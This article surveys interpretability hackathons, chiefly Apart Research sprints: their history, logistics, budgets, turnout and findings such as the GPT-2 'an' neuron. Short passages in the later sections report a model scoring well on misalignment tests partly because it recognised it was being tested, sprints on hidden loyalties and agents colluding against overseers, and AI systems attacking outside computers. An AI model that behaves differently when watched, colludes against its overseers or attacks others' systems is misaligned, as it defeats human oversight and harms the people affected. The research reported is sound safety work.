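# Interpretability hackathons and weekend research sprints

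## What interpretability sprints are and where they came from

An interpretability sprint is a weekend research event at which small teams study the inside of a neural network and hand in a short written report. Organisers also call it a hackathon, after the programming contests that follow the same format. Apart Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs the best-known series, which was first called Alignment Jam and is now called Apart Sprints. Anyone can sign up, including people who have never done research.

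The weekend starts with a talk. Alignment Jam (2023) scheduled its January event from 5 p.m. Central European Time on Friday to 7 p.m. on Sunday, with an expert's introduction at the start and an awards ceremony at the end. Participants form groups of two to six. Some work together at a local venue, known as a jam site, and the rest meet in GatherTown, a website where people move avatars around a virtual room and talk to whoever is nearby. A team typically settles on a question on Friday evening, often one from the organisers' list of ideas, then opens a ready-made notebook of code and spends Saturday running experiments on a model that someone else has trained. On Sunday the team writes up its results in a report template and uploads the report, usually with the code. In November 2022 teams had about 42 hours, including nights, from 7.30 p.m. on Friday to the deadline at 2 p.m. on Sunday.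 The teams then score one another's entries, and judges consider those scores when choosing the winners.

### What the teams study

Most sprint entries belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs are good. Because nobody writes the network's behaviour by hand, it works without anyone knowing which part does what.

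A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into small pieces called tokens, processes them through a stack of layers and gives a probability for every possible next token. For example, given "I climbed the apple tree and picked", OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 predicts "an". The layers contain neurons and attention heads. A neuron is a single unit whose activity on a given input is one number, which a researcher can read and change. In January 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found one neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an". *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps* (2023), by Esben Kran of Apart and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, describes their result. An attention head moves information from earlier words to later ones. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then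 has John hand a drink to somebody, certain heads in GPT-2 carry the name Mary to the end of the sentence. A circuit is a set of such components that together carry out a task. Another January team, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to pick a pronoun that matches a person's name.

Researchers use activation patching and ablation to test a component by interfering with it. In patching, they copy internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Miller and Neo saved GPT-2's activity on the apple-tree sentence and pasted it, layer by layer and then neuron by neuron, into a run on the same sentence about a lemon tree, where the right next word is "a". They could then see which parts pushed the prediction towards "an". In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs.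 In November 2022, Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil ablated the name-carrying heads and studied the backup heads that take over their function, as Kran and Nanda recounted in *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (2022).

The interference is meant to separate cause from coincidence, since a neuron might be active every time "an" comes up and still contribute nothing to the choice of the word. Nanda, who judged the January entries, made the same distinction in his published comment on the "an" neuron. He singled out the patching results as the convincing part and treated the rest of the notebook as weaker evidence.

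### Why two days could be enough

Training a language model takes a lot of computing, but patching an existing one takes seconds. GPT-2 is free to download, and even the Large version, with 774 million weights, fits on the free graphics processor in Google Colab, a service for running code notebooks in a browser. So a team can test an idea and find that it is wrong in a single morning, then try another.

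Software removed much of the remaining delay. Nanda had written a library that loads a model such as GPT-2 and lets the user read or overwrite its internal activity with a few lines of code. It was called EasyTransformer when he used it in a ninety-minute opening talk in November 2022, and had been renamed TransformerLens by January. Apart Research added a public collection of templates, which it still keeps online as "interpretability-starter". Alignment Jam said the purpose was to let people do research "instead of browsing Stack Overflow", the website where programmers look up answers. The January weekend also produced a teaching aid, Stefan Heimersheim's guide to studying a transformer in fifty lines of code or fewer. It appears in LessWrong's *Alignment Jam*, a list of posts that came out of the hackathons.

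Teams also used tools built by one another and by Nanda. Mathwin and Corlouer combined his demonstration notebook with ACDC, a program by Arthur Conmy that searches for circuits automatically. Michelle Lo, working alone, took her data from Neuroscope, Nanda's online catalogue of the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several models, and had GPT-3 describe what those texts had in common. Neither entry would have been feasible in a weekend if the entrants had needed to build these tools first.

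The January 2023 event page directed participants to Nanda's list of more than 200 research ideas in mechanistic interpretability. The field was young enough that two people with a free weekend could be the first to try a simple experiment. Nanda said of the "an" neuron work that he had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to single neurons before and had not been sure it would succeed.

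All of this speeds up reaching a first finding much more than checking it well. Miller and Neo set out to explain how GPT-2 predicts when to use "an". After the weekend and a later write-up, they had found a neuron that matters for this but still had no full explanation. A circuit found in a small model may also have no counterpart in a large one, and GPT-2 was already three years old and far behind the leading models when the hackathons started. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, listed scaling up to complex models among the open challenges and called for clearer concepts and agreed standards.

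The same setup can also serve a more modest goal than original research. Cornell AI Alignment's *AI Interpretability Mini-Hackathon* gave students a prepared Colab notebook and asked them to replicate a published result on whether a model's internal activity can be used to detect false statements. The students used Gemma 3 270M, an open Google model smaller than GPT-2 Large.

### From a trial run to a series

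Apart was a new organisation when it began running hackathons. The oldest post in *Apart Research*, LessWrong's list of posts by and about the group, is the call for its first hackathon, dated 12 September 2022. A newsletter and a website for sharing research ideas followed within weeks. Kran hosted and wrote up the early events, and he now sits on Apart's board.

In that first call, *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon* (2022), the organisers said they wanted to test whether such events could produce real results and ideas, make participants more confident as researchers, and serve as a scalable way into alignment work (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Participants probed language models from the outside, through prompts and replies, as a psychologist might, so the subject was not yet interpretability in the sense used here. The idea came from a post by Buck Shlegeris,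 an AI safety researcher who is now also on Apart Research's board, according to its *About* page. One team found that a model prompted to be both truthful and agreeable was less truthful than one prompted only to be truthful.

Teams first opened the models up in November, at the event that Kran, Apart and Nanda hosted together. The table lists the main events, beginning with Apart's first hackathon:

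| Date | Organiser | Theme | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Apart Research | Language models studied from the outside | 7 |
| 11–13 November 2022 | Apart Research with Neel Nanda | Interpretability | 25 |
| 20–22 January 2023 | Apart Research with Neel Nanda | Mechanistic interpretability | 15 |
| 14–16 April 2023 | Apart Research with local groups | Interpretability, second edition | – |
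| 31 May–2 June 2024 | Apart Research, PIBBSS and Simplex | Computational mechanics | – |
| 22–25 November 2024 | Apart Research and Goodfire | Reprogramming AI models | – |
| 30 May–1 June 2025 | Apart Research and Martian | Interpretability of model routers | – |
| 5–7 June 2026 | Volunteers on a Discord server | Mechanistic interpretability | – |

The announcements of the later events predate them and so contain no count of entries.

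Apart Research also ran hackathons on other themes. Between the November and January events, it held one on testing AI systems, which drew 11 projects. The numbering had reached seven by April 2023, when a student group at the Swiss university EPFL advertised its local site as "AJ#7" in Lausanne AI Alignment's *AI safety Hackathon*.

From 2024 on, outside partners shaped the interpretability events. In *Computational Mechanics Hackathon (June 1 & 2)*, Shai (2024) invited people to apply computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of structure and prediction, to transformers, and the theory's proponents held office hours online. The partner that November was Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In its local announcement, *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, AISIG asked for work on a model's internal features and for tools and dashboards to monitor changes to them. In 2025,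 Apart Research held the *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon* in San Francisco with Martian, a company whose software decides which of several models should answer a query.

The most recent event in the table, *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026), had no company behind it and no prize. Its title suggests it was the fourth in a series. It ran on Discord with three short meetings over the weekend, and its organisers left the ranking to the default voting system of the website that hosted the entries. The contact was Victor Levoso, who appears to have been on one of the seven teams at Apart's first hackathon. By then a small community could run a sprint with a chat channel and an upload page, because the models, the library and the tutorials were free.

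### How the setting changed

Apart itself has largely moved on from interpretability. The calendar for October 2025 to April 2026 in Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* lists weekends on forecasting, defensive technology, manipulation by AI, governance, AI control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is working against its users) and biosecurity, but none devoted to interpretability. Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), held in July, was about models built to serve somebody's interests without disclosing it, and Apart Research's *AI Collusion Research Sprint* (2026), held in October, was about AI agents that coordinate against the people overseeing them. A team at either event could use interpretability methods, for example to detect a hidden loyalty from a model's internal activity, but understanding the network would no longer be the main goal, as it was in 2022.

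Two of the leading interpretability teams have made a similar move. On 1 December 2025 the Google DeepMind team under Nanda, who had opened and judged the early hackathons, announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the team's experience with sparse autoencoders as one reason. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved the standard scores, chiefly how faithfully the features reconstruct the original activity, but could not tell how much a better score mattered. When the researchers used the features to build classifiers meant to stay accurate on unfamiliar data, the features mostly failed to give the expected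 advantage. The team concluded that a project needs a proxy task, meaning an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards safety.

Their example to follow was Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored a perfect 0% on existing tests for misaligned behaviour, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple technique had worked better than more complex methods.

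A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from them. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest, incremental steps. Nanda and his colleagues did not call ambitious reverse-engineering useless or ask others to stop. The disagreement matters for weekend research because a project like the "an" neuron is curiosity-driven almost by definition. By the DeepMind team's current standard, it would count for little until someone connected it to a task. But the team's preference for simple methods and quick objective tests suits a 48-hour format rather well.

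A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted, from trying to fully understand networks over the long term to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less. Another was a series of real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside computers, that called for investigating what the model had been "thinking". Such investigations need access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic does not release the weights of these models, so weekend teams have to work with open models instead.

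## How a sprint weekend is organised

Apart Research picks the sprint's theme, finds speakers and judges, runs the sign-up page and pays for the prizes. Local groups that want to take part find a room and provide food. Entry is free and anyone can drop out, so much of the organising aims to keep newcomers motivated from sign-up to a finished report.

### Recruitment

Signing up takes a few minutes. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), a December event on distinguishing autonomous AI agents from those steered by a person, requires only a name, an email address and a location. Questions about AI safety experience and project ideas are optional. If someone signs up through a friend's link and wins a prize, Apart pays the friend the same amount.

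When sign-up is free, many people who register never come. Apart asked people to sign up for its first hackathon only if they expected to attend, but about half still stayed away. A local group in Budapest had about 13 sign-ups and 10 attendees at its first event, then about 45 sign-ups and roughly half as many attendees at its second. Such unpredictable turnout makes it hard to choose a room or order food. The Budapest group later recommended asking people to confirm two days before the event, because when it asked earlier, many confirmed but did not turn up.

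Local participants also have to register twice. In *Hackathon*, its notice for one site of the 2025 sprint with Martian, Trajectory Labs told people that to take part they had to register on Apart's page as well as reply to the notice.

### Friday evening

The opening talk has to give beginners enough background to choose a question that same evening. According to *Results from the language model hackathon*, Ian McKenzie spoke at Apart's first hackathon about inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. The organisers presented at the only local site while sharing the screen with online participants. They could not record the session that way, so people who joined later missed it. By January 2023, Alignment Jam was directing latecomers to Friday's live stream.

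Teams need a question small enough for a weekend. For the November 2022 event, *Join the interpretability research hackathon* suggested reconstructing a network's input from its internal activity, or finding new ways to visualise what a model represents. People who did not write code could study how well humans understand pictures of a model's attention. Recent sprints also have tracks, such as the three at the December event: collecting records of real agents, simulating agents whose controller is known, and working out who controls an agent.

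Beginners tend to miss the lists and starter code, or forget them once the talk is over. A local host can remind them and set smaller goals during the weekend. A team might think of three to five ideas, choose one, present a short proposal for feedback and then report progress halfway through.

Computing time needs planning too. ARENA (2025), a technical AI safety training programme, offered each team $400 of cloud credits for a September 2025 interpretability hackathon with Apart. Teams had to claim the credits by Friday, the day before the event began, because the provider did not process requests at weekends.

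Teams form after the talk, usually among strangers. A mixed team can combine a programmer with somebody who knows the subject, but if the gap in knowledge is too wide, the least experienced member may end up just watching. One confident person can also take over the discussion. The Budapest group asked on its sign-up form what kind of team people wanted, so it could put beginners together if they preferred. It also learned to ask every evening when people planned to return, because on some teams one member had waited in the morning for others who came much later or not at all.

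### Online and local venues

Apart's first hackathon took place mostly in GatherTown. Just before the opening talk, Esben Kran removed half of the chairs from the virtual room because he thought an overcrowded event would be more fun than an empty one. GatherTown worked well for seating teams together but poorly for questions and answers. For the next event, Apart moved the talk, the search for teammates and requests for help to Discord, a chat service, and kept the virtual room open for those who liked it.

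Local sites soon became a large part of the series. According to Apart Research's funding request *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, 13 hackathons had included more than 69 local events in over 30 places by mid-2023. Renan Araujo, who ran one local event for about 30 people as part of a Brazilian talent programme, commented on the request that finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work for his group alone. Erin Robertson, who hosted three events in London, said much the same. Both supported the request, but their reason is plausible because one set of speakers and judges can serve every site at once.

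The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026 had 17 local sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. AI Safety México, a volunteer group, ran two of them simultaneously, in Mérida and Guadalajara, and also supported remote participants. Preparation took about three months. The event had six organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six volunteers for 65 participants, or about two helpers for every three participants (fewer if some helpers had two roles). Partner universities and a state innovation centre provided the venues for free. The group spent 38,728 pesos, about $35 per participant, mainly on food and logistics.

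One of the harder problems was keeping the experience consistent between participants in two cities and those online. Another was that many participants expected to build a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version of a product that a start-up can release, rather than answer a research question. The organisers noticed this "industry MVP mindset" during a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day, so the mentors still had time to redirect them.

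None of the Mexican participants had done AI safety research before. The organisers considered it notable, given this, that one of their 19 entries ranked in the top 20% worldwide and four in the top half. But an average group of 19 entries would have about four in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half, so the Mexican ones were weaker than average, as one might expect from beginners. (Apart's catalogue lists only 14 entries under the two cities, perhaps because teams reported their own locations. The conclusion is the same with 14.)

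The site in Bogotá did much better, with six of its 11 entries in the top 20%. Its organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, began work six weeks beforehand and rented a large house where participants from other cities could also sleep. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* (2026) reports that talks were held around lunch so that they would not interrupt research, and that nobody had planned for a national election on the last day. The organiser's main constraint was time, rather than talent or money, because all the work had to fit into nights and weekends around a full-time job.

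### Mentors, the report and the deadline

A mentor can tell a team on Saturday morning that its question is too big, when the team might otherwise not find out until Sunday. Online participants can ask for help on Discord at any hour, but newcomers are often too shy to do so. Local hosts can reach them by visiting each team a couple of times a day. Even a host with no technical background can help a team describe its problem and then post the question for the mentors.

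In Bogotá, the six speakers who came in person also worked as mentors, and three more people were available online from Europe. AI Safety México also had mentors, speakers and judges available throughout the weekend, although the Bogotá organiser believed that no other site had expert mentors the whole time. Mentoring might help to explain Bogotá's results, but the two sites differed in other ways, including who came, and 11 entries are too few to isolate its effect.

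The form of the entry has become stricter. In its first call, *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, Apart asked for a presentation of less than five minutes. Two months later teams had to submit a PDF report, and in June 2026 it had to be four to eight pages long. A template saves teams from designing a document on Sunday night and makes the entries easier to compare. For the December 2026 event Apart requires a title, a summary and the PDF. Code, slides and a recording are optional, so the judges may not be able to rerun a team's experiments.

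The deadline for submitting reports has moved later since 2022. In November of that year the award ceremony began four hours after the deadline, so the reviewers had one afternoon for 25 entries. By March 2023 Apart was accepting reports until 4 a.m. on Monday, Central European Time, and announcing winners on Wednesday. The sprints of late 2026 close at 11.59 p.m. on Sunday "Anywhere on Earth", meaning in the last time zone to reach midnight, which is 11.59 a.m. on Monday in London. The later deadline gives teams more time to write, but it also makes skipping a night's sleep more tempting, as in Bogotá, where twelve people were still finishing their reports at 5 a.m.

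Few participants work all the hours available. At Apart's first hackathon, which lasted 44 hours, people worked 17 hours on average, and some worked only a few. One participant won a prize despite being at a retreat the same weekend. The 15 participants submitted seven entries, so each entry took an average of about 36 hours of work, or roughly one person's working week.

### From sign-up to entry

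The table shows how many people signed up, how many took part and how many entries they produced. The two June 2026 rows cover local sites of a single sprint.

| Event | Sign-ups | People taking part | Entries | Entries per 100 sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, autumn 2022 | 29 | 15 | 7 | 24 |
| Interpretability, November 2022 | 147 | about 70 | 25 | 17 |
| Mexican sites, June 2026 | 106 | 65 | 19 | 18 |
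| Bogotá site, June 2026 | 179 | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| AI incidents, September 2026 | 971 | – | 234 | 24 |

At both events in 2022, about half of the people who signed up were on a team that submitted an entry. There were 25 entries from 147 sign-ups, and the average team had nearly three members. In Bogotá, 33 of 179 applicants attended, and 25 of those 33 submitted a report.

The September 2026 figures come from *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026), an account by one of the judges that does not give team sizes. If everyone had worked alone, 24% of the people who signed up would have finished. If teams had been as large as in November 2022, the share would have been about 67%, well above the share at either 2022 event. Teams were probably smaller in September 2026, though more people may have persisted.

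Apart Research's participant totals probably include many people who signed up but submitted nothing, and some who never came. In late 2025 Apart counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports over 45 hackathons, or about ten people per report. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) gives more than 500 participants and 70 projects for a January 2026 sprint on manipulation, or about seven people per project. Teams are rarely that large.

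### What a weekend costs

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 to Apart for four hackathons. The table lists these grants alongside Apart's later budgets and estimates.

| Figure | Amount | Hackathons | Amount per hackathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grants | $130,050 | 4 | about $32,500 |
| Apart's funding request, 2023 | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
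| Apart's estimate, spring 2025 | $50,000 | 3 | about $16,700 |
| Apart's estimate, late 2025 | $12,500 | 1 | $12,500 |

These amounts do not all cover the same things. The 2023 request included $35,000 for a project manager, $10,000 for prizes and $5,000 for everything else. The grants may have paid for a lot of food, since Apart once allowed local sites $75 per person. It later told local groups to apply for their own funding.

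In late 2025 Apart said that $12,500 would launch a hackathon for 300 or more people, which is at most $42 each. If the 300 are sign-ups and only half of them take part, the cost is about $83 per participant. At the ratios of the 2022 events, 300 sign-ups would produce 51 to 72 entries, at roughly $170 to $245 each. That is very cheap for a week's work by one person, mainly because so many people and companies contribute for free.

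Donated computing alone may be worth more than the cash. Apart's partners offered each team $400 of it, so 60 teams could use up to $24,000. For judging, Apart told Schipper to allow 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. At that pace, reading all 234 entries once takes 78 to 117 hours. The April 2026 biosecurity sprint had more than 40 judges. The estimate also leaves out most of the cost of Apart's permanent staff, about four full-time people in late 2025, because it treats the existing organisation as already paid for.

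A local venue costs extra. The Bogotá site spent about $3,430, or $104 per participant, and Apart paid about $3,030 of the total. The rented house was only $16 of the $104. Food came to $48, more than the Mexican organisers spent on everything, and the rest included furniture, travel, advertising and AI tools. Neither figure includes pay for the organisers.

Apart gave out $2,000 in prizes at its first hackathon, half of it donated by the nonprofit Nonlinear, and $2,200 at the November event. Prizes have since grown with help from sponsors, and a sprint in November 2025 offered more than $20,000. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), held in November on the risks of many AI agents interacting, offered $4,000 worldwide, from $2,000 for first place to $200 for fifth. Participants at the Los Angeles venue could also compete for a separate $4,000, with a live audience vote.

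Sprint weekends are cheap to run, but Apart Research still ran short of money. In spring 2025 it appealed for $954,800 to cover 12 months, warning that its funding would run out in June. Nearly three quarters of the budget was pay for eight full-time staff. Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months, but then did not get a grant it was counting on from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was also short of money. Apart said it needed at least $238,700 to keep research and events going for three months. It survived and ran five more hackathons by late November, with about half as many staff.

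### Sprints run by volunteers

A sprint can do without most of this. The volunteers behind *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* needed only their Discord server and a page on itch.io, a site for independent video games that also hosts game-making contests. Teams could upload their work to the page at any time during a 55-hour window. The event took up the volunteers' time but cost almost no money.

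Apart also used itch.io for its early hackathons, but judges made the final decision there. Without judges, the ranking depends entirely on how itch.io counts votes. The site averages each entry's ratings. If an entry has received fewer ratings than the median entry, the site lowers its average by multiplying it by the square root of the ratio between its number of ratings and the median number. In November 2022 the median was nine, so an entry with eight ratings kept 94% of its average and one with seven kept 88%. This correction stops an obscure entry from winning on one or two high ratings, but it can also lower the rank of a good report that too few people opened.

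## What a team can find out in two days

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo spent the January 2023 weekend studying how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The right article depends on the word that follows it, but the model produces one token at a time. To choose correctly, it needs some indication of that word before producing it.

The pair uploaded a report, *We Discovered An Neuron* (2023), at the end of the weekend. On 11 February, 20 days later, they published an extended version on LessWrong, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), which explains the method in more detail.

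### Two prompts that differ by one word

Miller and Neo first needed a prompt after which the model would predict "an". They had trouble finding one, gave up on GPT-2 Small and switched to GPT-2 Large. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". Without the first sentence, the model tends to continue with something else, such as "up". With it, GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%.

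For the second prompt they replaced "apple" with "lemon", and the model switched to "a". The rest of the text is identical, so any difference in the network's activity between the two runs must come from that word. They borrowed this design from the earlier study of sentences about Mary and John.

Miller and Neo also needed a number to track, and they used the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". A logit is the score a language model computes for each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. If the difference is 1, "an" is about 2.7 times as probable as "a", because the ratio of the two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both logits equally, so a part of the network that only detects that some article is due has no effect on the measure.

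### From 36 layers to one

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. Each layer has a block of attention heads followed by a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every block reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits.

With the logit lens, a researcher applies that final conversion to the running total after each layer, as if the network ended there, and sees which token would score highest. When Miller and Neo did this on the apple prompt, the difference moved towards "a" over the first 30 or so layers. They guessed that these layers mostly detect that an article is due, and favour "a" because it is more common. After the MLP in layer 31, the difference jumped towards "an".

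This shows where the score changes, but it does not test what happens if the layer behaves differently. For that they used activation patching, from the apple run into the lemon run, one layer at a time. They scored each patch by how much of the original preference for "an" it brought back:

recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) ÷ (apple difference − lemon difference)

A score of 1 means the patch restored the full apple result, and 0 means it changed nothing. A patch that pushes the model further towards "a" gets a negative score. Suppose the logit difference is 1 on the apple prompt and −3 on the lemon prompt, and a patch raises the lemon result to −1. The score is then (−1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.5. The model would still predict "a", so a patch can recover a lot without changing the predicted word.

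The attention results suggested that information about the apple reaches the word "picked" at layer 26. Among the MLPs, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 probably has an uninteresting explanation. Neel Nanda's best guess was that the first MLP in GPT-2 finishes turning each input word into a form that later layers can use, so restoring it is roughly the same as putting the apple back into the sentence. Patching the layer 31 MLP recovered 49% of the difference.

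The two methods do not quite agree, since the logit lens makes layer 31 look responsible for the whole switch. When a reader asked why, Miller and Neo replied that they did not know. They suggested that a later layer might add to the score of "a" on the lemon prompt, which patching layer 31 would barely affect.

### From one layer to one neuron

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Large has 5,120 neurons, which do not feed into each other, so a researcher can patch them individually. Miller and Neo did this for all of layer 31, and neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, slightly more than the whole layer recovered. The other 5,119 neurons therefore added nothing overall on this pair of prompts, though some may have increased the recovery while others reduced it.

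The experiment shows that the neuron's activity is enough to restore half of the effect, but not that the model needs the neuron. The direct way to test that is the reverse patch, from the lemon run into the apple run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the technique has many such subtleties and that the choice of metric has its own pitfalls. In the weekend report, the pair also flipped the sign of the neuron's activity, which is a cruder test than removing the activity because neurons in GPT-2 almost never become strongly negative by themselves.

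A result from a single pair of prompts could also be a fluke. One reader asked whether the two researchers had tried many similar tasks and "a" versus "an" was the one that happened to work. They answered that it was the first thing they had looked at, and that they kept going because they were excited to see a single neuron matter so much. They agreed that patching could only show the neuron's importance for this prompt.

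To check more widely, the team ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and recorded the neuron's activity at every position. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activity levels it always was. This is only a correlation, but the large sample makes a fluke much less likely.

The same run showed why a good prompt had been so hard to find. "An" occurred about 12,000 times in the text, but GPT-2 Large ranked it first only 1,500 times. Miller and Neo concluded that the model systematically under-predicts the word. The counts alone do not establish this, because a model could give "an" a reasonable probability of 30% in thousands of places and still rank another word first in all of them.

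### Why the neuron favours "an"

The remaining evidence comes from the model's weights. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, to the residual stream, multiplied by its level of activity. GPT-2 also has a list of the same length for every token, called the token's embedding. To get a token's logit at the end, the model multiplies the residual stream by the embedding number by number and adds up the results, which is known as a dot product. If *w* stands for the neuron's output weights and *e* for the embedding of "an", the match between them is:

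*w* · *e* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

Miller and Neo call this the neuron's congruence with the token. Multiplying it by the neuron's activity gives the neuron's direct effect on the token's logit, apart from a rescaling step just before the model's output.

The lists have 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the neuron's output weights are (1, −2, 0), the embedding of "an" is (2, −1, 1) and the embedding of "a" is (2, 1, 3). The congruence with "an" is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and with "a" it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. If the neuron's activity is 0.5 higher on the apple prompt than on the lemon prompt, patching it adds 2 to the logit of "an" and nothing to the logit of "a". That would account for the whole rise from −3 to −1 in the earlier example.

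The real neuron's congruence with "an" was far higher than with other tokens such as "any" and "had", and no other neuron in the model matched "an" as closely. So the neuron probably works directly, by adding something close to the embedding of "an" to the total, rather than by lowering the score of "a" or activating a later neuron that promotes "an". It also matches other forms of the word, such as "An".

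A reader questioned the use of the dot product, which depends on how large the weights are, and suggested comparing only their directions. Miller and Neo replied that size matters because a neuron with output weights 100 times as large shifts the logit 100 times as much. But congruence leaves out how active a neuron usually is. A neuron that matches a token closely but is rarely active may contribute less than a neuron that matches it less closely but is active all the time.

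The team then used congruence to look for neurons that predict other tokens. They first found neuron 1921 in layer 28, which matches "though" but also promotes "however". They therefore looked for neuron-token pairs in which the neuron and token were each other's best match, and ranked them by how far both matches were ahead of the runner-up. The top pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i". In all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activity correlated strongly with the model predicting the token. These were the five most promising cases in the model, so the results are weak evidence about how well congruence works for an ordinary neuron.

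### What the weekend achieved and what remained open

The summary of *We Discovered An Neuron* already contains the central result, a single neuron largely responsible for "an", found by patching neuron by neuron on a pair of prompts. Nanda then suggested, in a comment on the entry, plotting the neuron's activity over other texts and calculating its direct effect on the logits. The February post includes both in some form, so Miller and Neo most likely did this work after the weekend. The search for neurons that predict other tokens builds on this work and probably came later.

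Neuron 892 is late in the model, and Miller and Neo did not find out what activates it. When a reader asked, they said they had looked into it briefly. The residual stream starts to resemble the pattern that activates the neuron from about layer 16, and no single layer stands out as the cause. They also noticed that this pattern is similar to the embedding of "an". The neuron may therefore partly amplify a preference that earlier layers have already formed, in which case the more interesting part of the explanation is in those layers.

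Interpretability researchers later moved from studying single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, to using sparse autoencoders. Recent work suggests that neurons are worth studying again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

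### An automatic search for a pronoun circuit

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer used a program for most of their search for the circuit described in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (2023). They studied how the model completes questions such as "John is a good friend, isn't", where the next word should be "he". They wrote a set of these questions and a comparison set that replaced the name with "That person" to remove any indication of gender.

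They then ran the program, ACDC, which treats the model as a web of connections between components. It goes through the connections one at a time and replaces what passes along each with activity from the comparison sentences. If this changes the model's performance by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC cuts the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. On another task, comparing numbers, ACDC kept only 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small.

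If the threshold is too low, the circuit keeps connections that hardly matter, and if it is too high, the program cuts parts that the task requires. No value is obviously correct, so the search produces a range of circuits and the researchers have to pick one.

Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit kept 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of the pairs of attention head and token position. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a ten-token sentence would have 1,440 such pairs, and 5% would be 72. Nanda suspected that the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, because most words in the sentence are probably irrelevant to the pronoun.

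The share also depends on the task. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) studied whether the model writes "walk" or "walks". A small fraction of the component-token pairs nearly matched the full model's performance on the basic task, but more complex versions needed substantially more pairs. The pronoun questions were simple and similar to one another, which probably helped keep that circuit small.

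Another of the circuits did better than the full model. This can happen because some parts of a model push towards the wrong answer, and removing them raises the score. But a circuit should explain the model's mistakes too, so one that outperforms the model is in one respect a worse description of it. Mathwin and Corlouer called their circuit preliminary and said that the algorithm behind it needed more work. They had identified the parts involved but had only a rough idea of what each part does.

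### Backup heads, Connect Four and soft prompts

The November 2022 project on backup heads addressed a problem with ablation. Earlier researchers had found that when they removed the name-carrying heads, backup heads took over. The output hardly changes in such cases, so an important head can look useless.

The takeover might also have been an artefact. Setting a head's output to zero puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which might make the other heads behave unusually. Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil therefore ablated the heads in several different ways. Similar backup behaviour appeared each time, which makes the artefact explanation much less plausible. They also found "backup backup heads", which take over when the backup heads are ablated too. They did not establish what causes a backup head to change its behaviour, which Nanda said was the question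 he would most like to see answered.

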